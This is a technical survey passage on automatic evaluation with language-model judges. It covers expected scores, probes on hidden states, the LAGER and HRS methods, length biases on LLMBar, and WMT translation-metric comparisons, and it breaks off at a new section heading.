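Asking a judge to reason before it answers often improves a written verdict, but it can leave the expected score with nothing to average. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that written reasoning narrowed the distribution over marks and often made the judge less accurate. The probability of a mark before any reasoning has two parts:

p(mark) = Σ p(reasoning) × p(mark | reasoning)

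The sum runs over all the explanations the judge might write. Response A's probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 could arise because 10% of the possible explanations end in a 3, 60% in a 4 and 30% in a 5. Once the judge has written one explanation, the mark that follows is almost certain, so the expected score is almost equal to that mark.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found an extreme case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as a judge of factual claims. The judge wrote its reasoning and then chose between "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough information". Over 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 0.99998. In 57 of them, the judge took a side although the dataset's label was "conflicting", and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens. The judge may still have noticed the conflict. Two other judges, GPT-5.6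 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, recognised it in nearly two thirds of the cases where they made the same error, when Xu asked them about the evidence in a new conversation.

*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern for models that rated emotion in videos. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model put nearly all the probability on one score when reasoning was switched on, and spread it more widely when they used little or no reasoning.

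A short explanation does not always have this effect. In an example from Wang, Song and colleagues, a judge wrote that one travel blog post was much better than a disjointed rival, then gave the better post a probability of only 0.64. Their method also reduced the score-comparison inconsistency of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, from 58.8% to 49.3%, but this was still about twice that of the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics had damaged the DeepSeek model's ability to judge.

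An evaluator can recover the spread of a judge's verdicts by having it reason several times and counting the results. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, do this for comparisons that allow ties, using the counts of all three verdicts instead of keeping only the most common one. But the judge has to write out its reasoning every time, which loses the expected score's main practical advantage.

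Whether reasoning is worth that drawback depends on the judge and the task. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning still helped small judges to rank responses in pairs. It also makes sense when the judge has to work something out, as in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics questions. For simpler ratings, reasoning may not help even when the evaluator uses only the written mark. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that a judge agreed better with human annotators when it gave its mark before the explanation. Since the researchers needed only the mark, they could stop the judge there, which cut its output from about 150 tokens to ten.

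## The case for reading the judge's hidden states

An expected score uses more of the judge's computation than a written mark, but it still comes from the final step, which reduces a hidden state of several thousand numbers to probabilities for a few permitted answers. If this step loses or distorts information about quality, the judge may write the wrong verdict even though its hidden state represents the right one. An evaluator with an open-weight judge could then get a better score directly from the hidden state.

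### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from hidden states while the judge stays unchanged. The evaluator gives the judge an ordinary judging prompt for each of several hundred responses and saves the hidden state at the point where the verdict would begin. Each hidden state is then paired with a label, such as a person's "good" or "bad". Logistic regression finds one weight for each number in the hidden state:

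p(good) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the hidden state, **w** contains the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*) turns any number into a probability. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had learned weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.3. The sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, which σ would turn into a probability of 0.69 for "good".

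The evaluator has to test the probe on responses it was not trained on, because thousands of weights can fit a few hundred labels by accident. The evaluator can also train a second probe on shuffled labels. If that probe does better than chance, something is wrong with the test. Neither check rules out a shortcut. If people labeled most long responses as good, a probe that detects only length would pass both.

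Trained scoring layers are older than the current interest in probes. COMET, a widely used translation metric, encodes a source sentence, its translation and a reference, then passes their vectors through a small network trained on human ratings. A scalar reward model, which developers use to train chatbots on human preferences, is a language model whose output layer gives a single number instead of token probabilities. It is trained to give higher numbers to the responses people preferred than to the others. In both cases, training usually changes the underlying model too, so a good result does not show that the original model already represented quality. Training a probe leaves the hidden states unchanged, so if the probe succeeds, they must already have contained something that predicts the label.

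### Scores that need no labels

Hidden states can yield a score without any training. *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents LAGER, a method that multiplies the hidden state at every layer, not just the last, by the judge's output matrix. This gives each layer its own logits for the possible marks, as if the model had stopped there. LAGER then takes a weighted sum of the logits over the layers, applies softmax and computes the expected score.

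Suppose the last layer has logits of 6 for "4" and 2 for "5", and a middle layer has logits of 1 and 2. The last layer alone gives "5" a probability of 0.02, for an expected score of 4.02. Averaging the two layers gives logits of 3.5 and 2, which raises the probability of "5" to 0.18 and the expected score to 4.18. In early tests, some middle layers agreed with people better than the last layer did, but the best layer varied between datasets, so LAGER combines all the layers.

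The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings, averaged over three benchmarks and over prompts with and without written reasoning. "Equal weights" means a plain average of the layers. For the last column, Lai and colleagues tuned one weight per layer on a small set of human ratings.

| Judge | Written mark | Expected score | LAGER, equal weights | LAGER, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
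| Mistral-7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

With equal weights, LAGER needs no labels, and it beat the expected score for five of the six judges. It also reduced the need for written reasoning. On one benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B's written marks correlated with human ratings at 0.57 when the model reasoned first, while LAGER reached 0.61 without reasoning.

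The improvement may not carry over to other settings. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) ran LAGER with Qwen2.5-7B on 11 rating criteria. Its average correlation with human scores was 0.425, below the unmodified judge's 0.449.

A different label-free method works for comparisons. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) show the judge two responses and end the prompt with a sentence such as "Between Choice 1 and Choice 2, the more coherent summary is Choice". They run the judge once with "1" added and once with "2", and save the last token's hidden state each time. Subtracting one from the other cancels what the two runs have in common, such as the topic. To remove the difference between the tokens "1" and "2" themselves, they first subtract each token's average over the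 whole dataset:

**d** = (**h**₁ − mean **h**₁) − (**h**₂ − mean **h**₂)

The remaining variation between pairs should mainly reflect how well each completed sentence fits the judge's other information about the two responses. With labels, the evaluator can apply logistic regression to **d**. Without them, principal component analysis finds the direction along which **d** varies most, and each pair's position along that direction is its score. This analysis does not determine which end of the direction means "choose 1", so the evaluator must determine this another way, for example by checking a few pairs.

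Maiya and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters on three collections of text-quality ratings and three of common-sense questions. The prompted judges were fairly strong, since their verdicts came from the probabilities of "1" and "2" averaged over both orders. The label-free probes still did better in every case but one, with the smallest model. Within a model family, a probe on a small model almost always did better than prompting a much larger one.

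### Learning from other models' opinions

If a small model's hidden states are more useful than its replies, an evaluator may not need a large judge. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that judging a text takes less capacity than writing one. To test this, they had Llama-3-8B solve problems from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (advanced science). DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, then scored the solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including logic, factual accuracy and fluency.

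The INSPECTOR method trains probes to predict those marks from the hidden states of four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It summarises each layer in several ways, such as averaging over all tokens or using only the last one, ranks the layers by how well they predict the marks, and combines up to five of the best. One version of the probe predicts the exact mark, and another predicts only whether it is at least 4. Each training set had equal numbers of solutions with each mark, typically fewer than 100, so a probe could not succeed by always predicting the most common mark.

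The probes predicted the marks much better than the same small models did when prompted, and in many cases they performed almost as well as a large judge. But the marks came from DeepSeek-V3, not from people. INSPECTOR therefore shows that a small model's hidden states can predict the marks a large model gives. If DeepSeek-V3 overrates fluent but wrong solutions, a successful probe will overrate them too, and the test will count this as correct.

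Girrbach and colleagues also trained probes without human labels. One set learned from preferences based on GPT-4's ratings. Another learned from pairs written by a stronger and a weaker model, on the assumption that the stronger model's response was better. The two sets had almost the same accuracy on pairs.

These probes chose the preferred response in 73% of pairs for Prometheus 2, 78% for Qwen3 14B and 79% or 80% for Phi-4, four to seven percentage points better than the same judges' written marks. For Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, however, the probes did no better than the best score from output probabilities, which needs no training. Only Prometheus 2, which could not follow the prompts for those scores, clearly needed a probe.

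Probes did less well at rating single responses. Their correlation with the ratings was 0.48 for Qwen3 14B and at most 0.47 for Phi-4, and both judges' written marks correlated more strongly. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training on good and bad examples pushed the probes' scores towards the two extremes, where most probabilities of "yes" also lie.

### When the verdict is worse than chance

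The gap between verdicts and hidden states is largest on pairs designed to mislead a judge. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse response looks better on the surface. Averaged over both presentation orders, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, although their median accuracy on LLMBar's easier pairs was 89%. Probes on the judges' hidden states matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

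Most of that improvement could come from a preference for shorter responses, which a probe could learn from this benchmark's labels. The better response in these pairs is usually the shorter one, and always choosing the shorter one scores 79.9%. A simpler probe that used only one number per layer scored lower, at 75.8%.

Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and removed everything in the hidden states that a linear model could predict from those features. The main probe then reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In a separate check on length-balanced pairs, the simpler probe reached 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%. The hidden states contained information about which response was better that the verdicts did not reflect, but 84.6% greatly overstates the effect. Subtler surface features could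 account for part of the remaining effect.

The same study covered seven other sets of response pairs. The table orders all eight by how accurately a classifier given only the responses' lengths can predict the human label.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
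| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Probes helped most where length alone predicted the label well. On RewardBench 2, the length classifier beat the probe. On JudgeBench, the length classifier fell to about chance and the probe added almost nothing. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest running the length classifier first and training a probe only if the classifier reaches about 75% accuracy. Otherwise, averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders of the responses is usually enough.

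They also predicted that probes would not help when a judge scores one response at a time against a rubric, because the judge has no second response to compare and so cannot favour one for its length or position. Results on two sets of human-rated texts in Indian languages supported this. On the first set, the average correlation with the human scores was −0.006 for the judges' written scores and 0.017 for the probes. On the second, it was 0.013 for the written scores and −0.053 for the probes.

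This is weak evidence that hidden states are no use for single responses. Neither method's scores showed any relation to the human scores, so the test shows little about judges that score reasonably well, and those are the judges whose scores LAGER improved. Mukherjee and Sitaram reconcile the results by arguing that hidden states help whenever the judge's output stage introduces the error. Such errors can come from misleading surface features or from badly calibrated probabilities for the marks.

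### Whether the judge used what the probe found

It is tempting to conclude from a successful probe that the judge knew the right answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that this conclusion combines:

- An observer can decode the human preference from the hidden states.
- The hidden states influence the verdict.
- The judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict.

The probes support the first claim. To test the second, the researchers took 41 judges and replaced the hidden state at one layer with the one from a run in which the two responses were swapped, then let the later layers continue. The earliest layer at which this edit changed the verdict was a median of 58% of the way through the model. Applying the output matrix to the hidden states did not reveal the verdict until about 91% of the way through. Middle layers can therefore determine a verdict before the output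 matrix can reveal it.

Neither experiment establishes the third claim. A hidden state might contain evidence of the better response that later layers do not use. The layer at which an edit first changed a judge's verdict did not predict how much a probe would improve on that judge. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden state that represented length, the judges lost their bias towards long responses but did not agree with people more often. *Judge Circuits* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) uses related interventions to trace why a judge's scores change with the answer format.

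A probe can be a useful scoring method whether or not the third claim is true. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small model on preferences labelled by the judge's verdicts, by probes or by humans. On LLMBar pairs, the model reached 46.3% accuracy with the verdicts as labels, 78.7% with the probe's labels and 82.5% with human labels. The improvement on RewardBench 2 was only one to three percentage points.

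### Finding errors with a limited review budget

Gulati and Wunder compared probes with the probability of "yes" for choosing which mathematics solutions to review. Each of their three models judged its own solutions. When the judge had to answer "yes" or "no", the researchers recorded the outputs of its attention heads, the separate units that bring in information from other tokens. The probe used the 32 heads that best separated right from wrong solutions in the training data.

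The table shows how many of the wrong answers a reviewer would find by checking the 5% of answers with the lowest scores.

| Model | Problems | Answers that were wrong | Errors found with the probability of "yes" | Errors found with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
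| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% |

The probe found more errors than the probability of "yes" in all six cases, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. For Gemma on GSM8K, a reviewer who checked 66 of the 1,319 answers would find 39 of the 80 errors using the probe and 21 using the probability of "yes". The gains on MATH were small partly because there was a limit to how many errors any method could find. Nearly half of Llama's MATH answers were wrong, so checking 5% of all its answers could find at most about 10.1% of the errors. The probe reached that limit, which means almost every answer it selected was wrong.

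A measure of the whole ranking can hide this advantage. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. For Qwen on GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.858 for the probe and 0.873 for the probability of "yes", a difference too small to be reliable. Yet when 5% of the answers were reviewed, the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Its lead shrank as more answers were reviewed, and at 20% neither Gemma nor Qwen showed a clear difference between the two methods on GSM8K.

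The probes worked less well on a dataset they were not trained on. When Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the test dataset's training problems. The probability of "yes", which needs no training, beat the transferred probe in five of six cases. The two datasets also differed in the numerical precision of the model's weights and in the maximum length of an answer, so the change of problems may not be the only cause of the drop.

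Mukherjee and Sitaram had the same difficulty with preferences. For each of their eight benchmarks, they tested probes trained on the other seven, and the probes beat the judge's verdicts on only one. A probe may therefore learn what predicts the label in one dataset, such as brevity, instead of quality in general. The evaluator needs labelled examples of the kind of material the probe will score, and new ones when that material changes.

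There is also some doubt about what the mathematics probes detected. A model's judgment of its own solution is usually right, so a probe trained on correctness could be measuring either the judgment or the correctness itself. To tell them apart, researchers would need enough solutions that the model misjudged.

### Changing the hidden state

The human ratings for a response often disagree, and a single correct label hides this. If three people give marks of 3, 4 and 4, a judge that matches them would put a probability of one third on 3 and two thirds on 4. Human-Residual Steering (HRS), the method that Lyu and colleagues introduce, adjusts the judge's hidden state at one layer so that its probabilities come closer to the spread of human ratings:

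**h**′ = **h** + *α***Va**

The matrix **V** contains a few directions in which the hidden state can move. The vector **a** determines how far the hidden state moves along each, and *α* scales the adjustment. A small trained component computes **a** for each response from the hidden state and the judge's original logits for the marks. The later layers then run as usual on the adjusted hidden state, and the evaluator reads the new probabilities.

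Lyu and colleagues first tested how much such an adjustment could help if it used the human ratings of the response being judged. They measured the gap between the judge's probabilities and the human ratings with Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the average distance over 14 benchmarks fell from 0.565 to 0.179. Restricting the adjustments to eight directions preserved most of this improvement.

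In actual use, the ratings of a new response are unknown, so HRS has to predict the adjustment. The predicted adjustment reduced the distance to 0.352 and raised the average Spearman correlation with mean human scores from 0.449 to 0.579, although HRS's training did not target those means. Like probes, HRS transferred poorly between benchmarks in preliminary tests, and it made some accurate predictions less accurate.

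### Giving every method the same labels

The main objection to most of these comparisons is that the probe is trained on labels that the prompted judge isn't given. A probe trained on 5,000 human preferences should beat a judge given only a short prompt, even if the judge's hidden states are no more informative than its output. A fair test would give both methods the same labels.

Mukherjee and Sitaram did this with 256 human labels per benchmark, using the simpler probe with one number per layer. They compared it with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights. The figures are averages over four judges.

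| Method | LLMBar, adversarial | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, no labels | 43.7% | 54.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Probe | 77.4% | 53.7% | 59.2% | 63.4% |
| LoRA | 88.1% | 53.7% | 75.3% | 72.4% |

Fine-tuning made better use of the labels, and on PKU-SafeRLHF the probe did worse than the verdicts. In a second test, with 3,349 labels and a single 24-billion-parameter judge, the probe reached 75.3% accuracy, while fine-tuning all of the judge's weights reduced its accuracy from 70.0% to 65.9%. But the researchers used default training settings and do not claim that probes beat well-tuned fine-tuning. The probe's practical advantage is that it had only 41 parameters, compared with 23.6 billion for the fine-tuned model.

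Maiya and colleagues got the opposite result for LoRA. With 5,000 examples, their supervised probes beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning for all three sizes of Gemma 2. Differences in the tasks, the probes and the fine-tuning settings are more likely causes of the disagreement than the number of labels, because a probe has few parameters to learn and should have its greatest advantage when labels are scarce.

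These tests don't isolate what the hidden states contribute, because fine-tuning changes the judge. A better test would compare HRS with a method that leaves the judge unchanged and learns from the same labels using only its output. Lyu and colleagues made this comparison. The best method that corrected the judge's output probabilities reduced the distance to human ratings from 0.565 to 0.377, and HRS reduced it to 0.352, so nearly 90% of HRS's improvement was available without hidden states. The remaining gain was small but consistent, with HRS doing better on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. LoRA reduced the distance further, to 0.338, but trained about 88 times as many parameters.

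Probes for finding errors have not been tested as strictly. Gulati and Wunder trained each probe on thousands of labelled solutions, but used no labels for the probability of "yes". They acknowledge that a fairer comparison would train the same classifier on output probabilities and surface features. Their results show that a probe is worth training when labels are available, but not how much of its advantage comes from the hidden states.

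The objection does not apply to methods that use no labels. LAGER with equal weights and the label-free probes of Maiya and colleagues both beat probabilities read from the same judges in most of their tests, so the improvement must come from the hidden states or from how the methods combine them. These results are better evidence for reading hidden states than the much larger gain on LLMBar, which depends on labels from a benchmark where the shorter response is usually right.

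## Which approach agrees best with human judges

A strong language model prompted for a verdict usually agrees with people better than embedding similarity or text probability does. But there are large exceptions. On some tasks, a count of shared words or characters matches human judgments better than every language model, and scores based on a small model's hidden states or probabilities can match them better than its verdicts do. Most comparisons change the judging model and its input along with the approach, so they can't show how much of a difference comes from the approach.

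### Three approaches on the same 450 responses

Wang and colleagues tested all three approaches on the same responses. They took 50 instructions from each of three tasks: translating a program into another programming language, writing a function from a description, and summarising what code does. For each instruction, they collected responses from three code-writing models, drawn at random from a pool of twelve with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters. Two people scored every response from 1 to 5 on two qualities, such as readability and consistency with the code, then gave it an overall mark. The human score was the average of the two overall marks.

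The table shows how well the best method of each kind correlated with the human scores on each task (Pearson correlation).

| Method | Code translation | Code generation | Code summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-based | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Embedding-based | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Probability-based | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| Word overlap | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| One rater with the other | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

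Prompting clearly won only on code translation. A correct translation can differ greatly from the reference program, which makes methods that measure resemblance less reliable, while a judge model that can process both languages can compare the response with the original code. On code generation, prompting's lead over word overlap is too small to mean much. With 150 responses, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.76, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because the responses come in groups of three. Wang and colleagues suggest that word overlap did well because the task depends on calling a project's own functions correctly. The reference contains the right calls, and the judge models had little information about those functions.

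On summarisation, ROUGE-L agreed with human judges more closely than any language model did. Many of the outputs were step-by-step explanations, which share few words with a short reference. Overlap metrics therefore give them low scores, but the prompted judges often accepted them.

The approaches also ranked the responses quite differently, with a Spearman correlation of at most 0.47 between methods from different approaches. Embedding-based scores correlated much more strongly with word-overlap scores, at up to 0.81 on translation, 0.80 on generation and 0.57 on summarisation. For code, BERTScore and MoverScore mostly reproduced the ranking of an overlap metric that needs less computation, and they agreed with people less well than that metric did on generation and summarisation.

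Methods that disagree can be worth combining, and Wang and colleagues suggest using prompted judges alongside overlap metrics for summaries, but the gain is likely to be modest. ROUGE-L had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the human scores, and GPT-4o had 0.25. If the two correlate with each other at 0.20, the highest value between prompted general-purpose judges and overlap metrics on this task, the best weighted sum of their scores would have a correlation of about 0.51 with the human scores.

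### A problem with the pairwise results

Wang and colleagues also asked the output-based judges to compare responses in pairs, with ties allowed. They treated human scores less than half a point apart as a tie. This made about a third of the pairs ties, so guessing would be right a third of the time. BatchEval did best on code translation, with 65.3% of its verdicts correct. No judge exceeded 55% on generation or 42% on summarisation.

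All three methods judged pairs of code translations very inconsistently. When the researchers swapped the two translations, GPT-4o kept its judgment for only 13.3% of pairs, G-Eval for 17.3% and BatchEval for 21.3%.

These consistency figures conflict with the reported accuracy figures. A judge that reaches different verdicts in the two orders can be right in at most one of them. If G-Eval were consistent for 17.3% of pairs, its accuracy could not exceed 17.3% plus half of 82.7%, which is 58.7%, yet the study reports 64.7%. The accuracies reported for GPT-4o and BatchEval also exceed the limits calculated this way. The study may have counted "First" in both orders as the same judgment, even though "First" refers to the other response after a swap. In that case, a low figure would suggest more consistent verdicts. The earlier tests by Zheng and colleagues and by Whitehouse and colleagues are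 more reliable evidence that order affects verdicts, and they found far less inconsistency.

Based on their results, Wang and colleagues recommend scoring responses one at a time. But in *PEAR*, a metric that compared two translations outperformed closely matched metrics that scored each translation alone. Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post trained the metric on human scores to predict which translation is better and by how much. They also trained it to reverse its answer when the translations swapped places.

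### What changed along with the approach

The output-based results in the table come from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, two of the strongest models of their time. The embedding-based methods used UniXcoder, an encoder for code, and the probability-based methods used the older davinci-002. The output-based methods therefore had stronger models as well as a different approach.

MoverScore beat two smaller prompted judges on generation and summarisation. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, with 16 billion parameters, had correlations of 0.46 on translation, 0.28 on generation and −0.17 on summarisation. Prometheus 2 had 0.39, 0.40 and −0.17. The approaches also had unequal numbers of attempts, since the best output-based score is the highest of nine, while the embedding-based and probability-based scores are each the higher of two.

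The comparison in the 2023 G-Eval paper by Liu, Iter and colleagues has the same weakness. It used SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings of four qualities. The average Spearman correlations with those ratings were 0.165 for ROUGE-L, 0.225 for BERTScore, 0.385 for BARTScore, 0.417 for GPTScore and 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, G-Eval reached only 0.401, slightly below GPTScore, so prompting outperformed the best probability-based method only with the stronger model.

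In Wang and colleagues' study, the human raters, the overlap metrics, BERTScore, MoverScore and GPTScore had a reference text, while FFLM, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 did not. On summarisation, a short reference would have shown the raters what kind of answer the task called for, which may partly explain the prompted judges' poor agreement with them.

What a judge is shown can matter more than which judge is used. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) kept the judge, the prompt and the scoring the same and varied only what the judge saw. In one example, an assistant replied that it could not determine the cost of adding a second floor to a house from the passages it had retrieved. In three separate runs, a judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

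On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking text against its source, three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. Access to the source made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

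A reference helps less reliably. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge of news summaries a correct reference summary but no article, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, compared with 0.565 when it had neither. Giving the judge the article improved its precision, the share of errors the judge reports that are real, but adding the reference removed 82% of that improvement. A judge may treat a difference from the reference as a mistake even when both summaries are acceptable. The reference did help on questions with one right answer.

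### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of the approach, researchers would test every method with the same open-weight model and the same set of human-scored responses. They would give each method the source alone, the reference alone and then both. The methods would then differ only in whether they use the model's hidden states, the probability of the response or a written verdict. Each method would also need the same number of human labels for choosing a layer, formula or prompt, because these choices can raise its correlation with human scores. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with weak and strong models.

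Some of the studies in earlier sections come close to a direct comparison of two approaches. In Bañeras-Roux and colleagues' tests on French transcripts, embeddings did better than prompting in the smallest models but worse in the two largest. Jia and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B's probabilities agreed with human judges far better than its answers did.

These results suggest that no approach is best for every model. A small model may fail at the added task of stating a judgment, but as models improve at it, prompting overtakes the alternatives. If that is right, prompting's large lead in Wang and colleagues' translation results applies to a choice between GPT-4o and UniXcoder, but it would shrink or reverse if both approaches had to use a small model.

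### Translation, where the test is annual

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition for automatic judges of translations. Its organisers collect human scores for the output of many translation systems. They then measure how well each automatic judge agrees with those scores, both on which systems are better overall (system-level agreement) and on individual passages (segment-level agreement).

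A judge can be good at comparing systems but poor at comparing individual passages, because averaging over many passages cancels out random errors. Suppose one system's translation is always slightly better than another's, but a judge recognises this in only 55% of passages. If its mistakes are independent, it will prefer the better system in a majority of 500 passages about 99% of the time.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) compared 48 automatic judges on 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 translation systems for each pair. Judges based on large language models led at the system level, but the top three at the segment level were chrF and two embedding-based metrics, BERTScore and YiSi-1. In recent years, metrics trained on human ratings had done better than these three.

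Lavie and colleagues call the segment-level result surprising and say that it needs more analysis. WMT's organisers had not expected it. Before the human scores arrived, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) described chrF++, a close relative of chrF, as a metric that had repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgments. One possible cause is the choice of passages. To save effort, the organisers sent people only the half of the passages that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. This may have made the translations easier for chrF to distinguish than they would normally be.

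The 2026 competition reversed the order. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces scores from the organisers' report for eight language pairs. The segment-level measure is the correlation between the judge's score differences between translations and the human score differences. The system-level measure is soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently the judge's scores and the human scores separate each pair of systems.

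| Judge | Type | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Prompted, no reference | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompted, no reference | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET22 | Encoder trained on human ratings | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | Overlap of word pieces | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| GEMBA-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | Prompted, no reference | 0.510 | 0.884 |
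| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.496 | 0.858 |

The best prompted judges now lead at both levels without seeing a reference. The model still matters more than the approach, since prompting Llama 3.3 did worse than counting characters. The prompt matters much less. Tencent's own method, TransRubric, which asks Gemini 3.6 Flash to list errors by type and severity before scoring, raised segment-level agreement only from 0.736 to 0.744.

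Llama's result does not show that open-weight models make poor judges in general. The organisers' report is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

COMET22 and BERTScore use the same encoder, XLM-RoBERTa-large, so the gap of 0.114 between them at the segment level shows roughly what training on human ratings adds. COMET22 also takes the source text as input, which may explain part of the gap. None of the judges in the table uses the probability of the translation, so these results don't test the probability-based approach.

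Better models may not explain the reversal, because much else changed between the two competitions. The segment-level measure and many of the language pairs were new. In 2025, professional translators wrote most of the references from scratch. According to WMT (2026), the 2026 references were either corrected machine translations or selected from automatically generated ones. This could help or hurt reference-based metrics, depending on which systems' wording the references resemble.

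### The same judge can look good or useless

Correlations from different datasets are also hard to compare because a metric's correlation with human scores tends to be lower when the texts vary little in quality. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested automatic metrics on translations of Galen, a second-century physician who wrote in Greek. For one text, the expert scores varied widely, with a mean of 79.9 and a standard deviation of 26.2, and BERTScore correlated with them at 0.85. For another, nearly all the translations were good, with a mean score of 95.2 and a standard deviation of 4.8, and no metric correlated significantly with the expert scores.

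BERTScore need not have been any less accurate on the second text. If a judge's score equals the human score plus an independent error, the correlation is:

correlation = *s* / √(*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the human scores and *e* is the standard deviation of the judge's errors. With *s* = 26.2, a correlation of 0.85 implies an *e* of about 16. If *e* stays the same and *s* falls to 4.8, the correlation drops to 0.28. A few terrible responses can therefore make a metric look reliable even if it cannot tell a good response from a very good one.

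This matters more as the models that write the responses improve. A correlation measured on a collection with many failed responses, such as the output of small models from 2023, is weak evidence of how a judge would rank two current chatbots. For the same reason, researchers should compare approaches within one dataset and be careful about concluding that judges are better at one task than another.

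### How close "near-human" is

Wang and colleagues describe the best judges as near-human on code translation and generation. Their figures make the judges look somewhat closer to people than they are, because the judges' target is the steadier average of two raters, while each rater's is one other person. If the raters' scores vary equally and correlate with each other at *ρ*, the judge's average correlation with a single rater is:

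correlation with one rater = correlation with the average × √((1 + *ρ*) / 2)

This lowers agreement on code translation from 0.81 to 0.78, compared with 0.86 between the two people. Agreement on code generation falls from 0.69 to 0.65, compared with 0.80 between the two people. "Near-human" is a fair description of the first result but overstates the second.

In some studies, a judge appears to beat people when it is compared with the average of several people's scores, but not when it is compared with one person's. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people. On one quality, the average judge correlated at 0.519 with the mean of the three people's scores and at 0.418 with one person's scores at a time. The correlation between two people was 0.474.

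### When judges agree with each other

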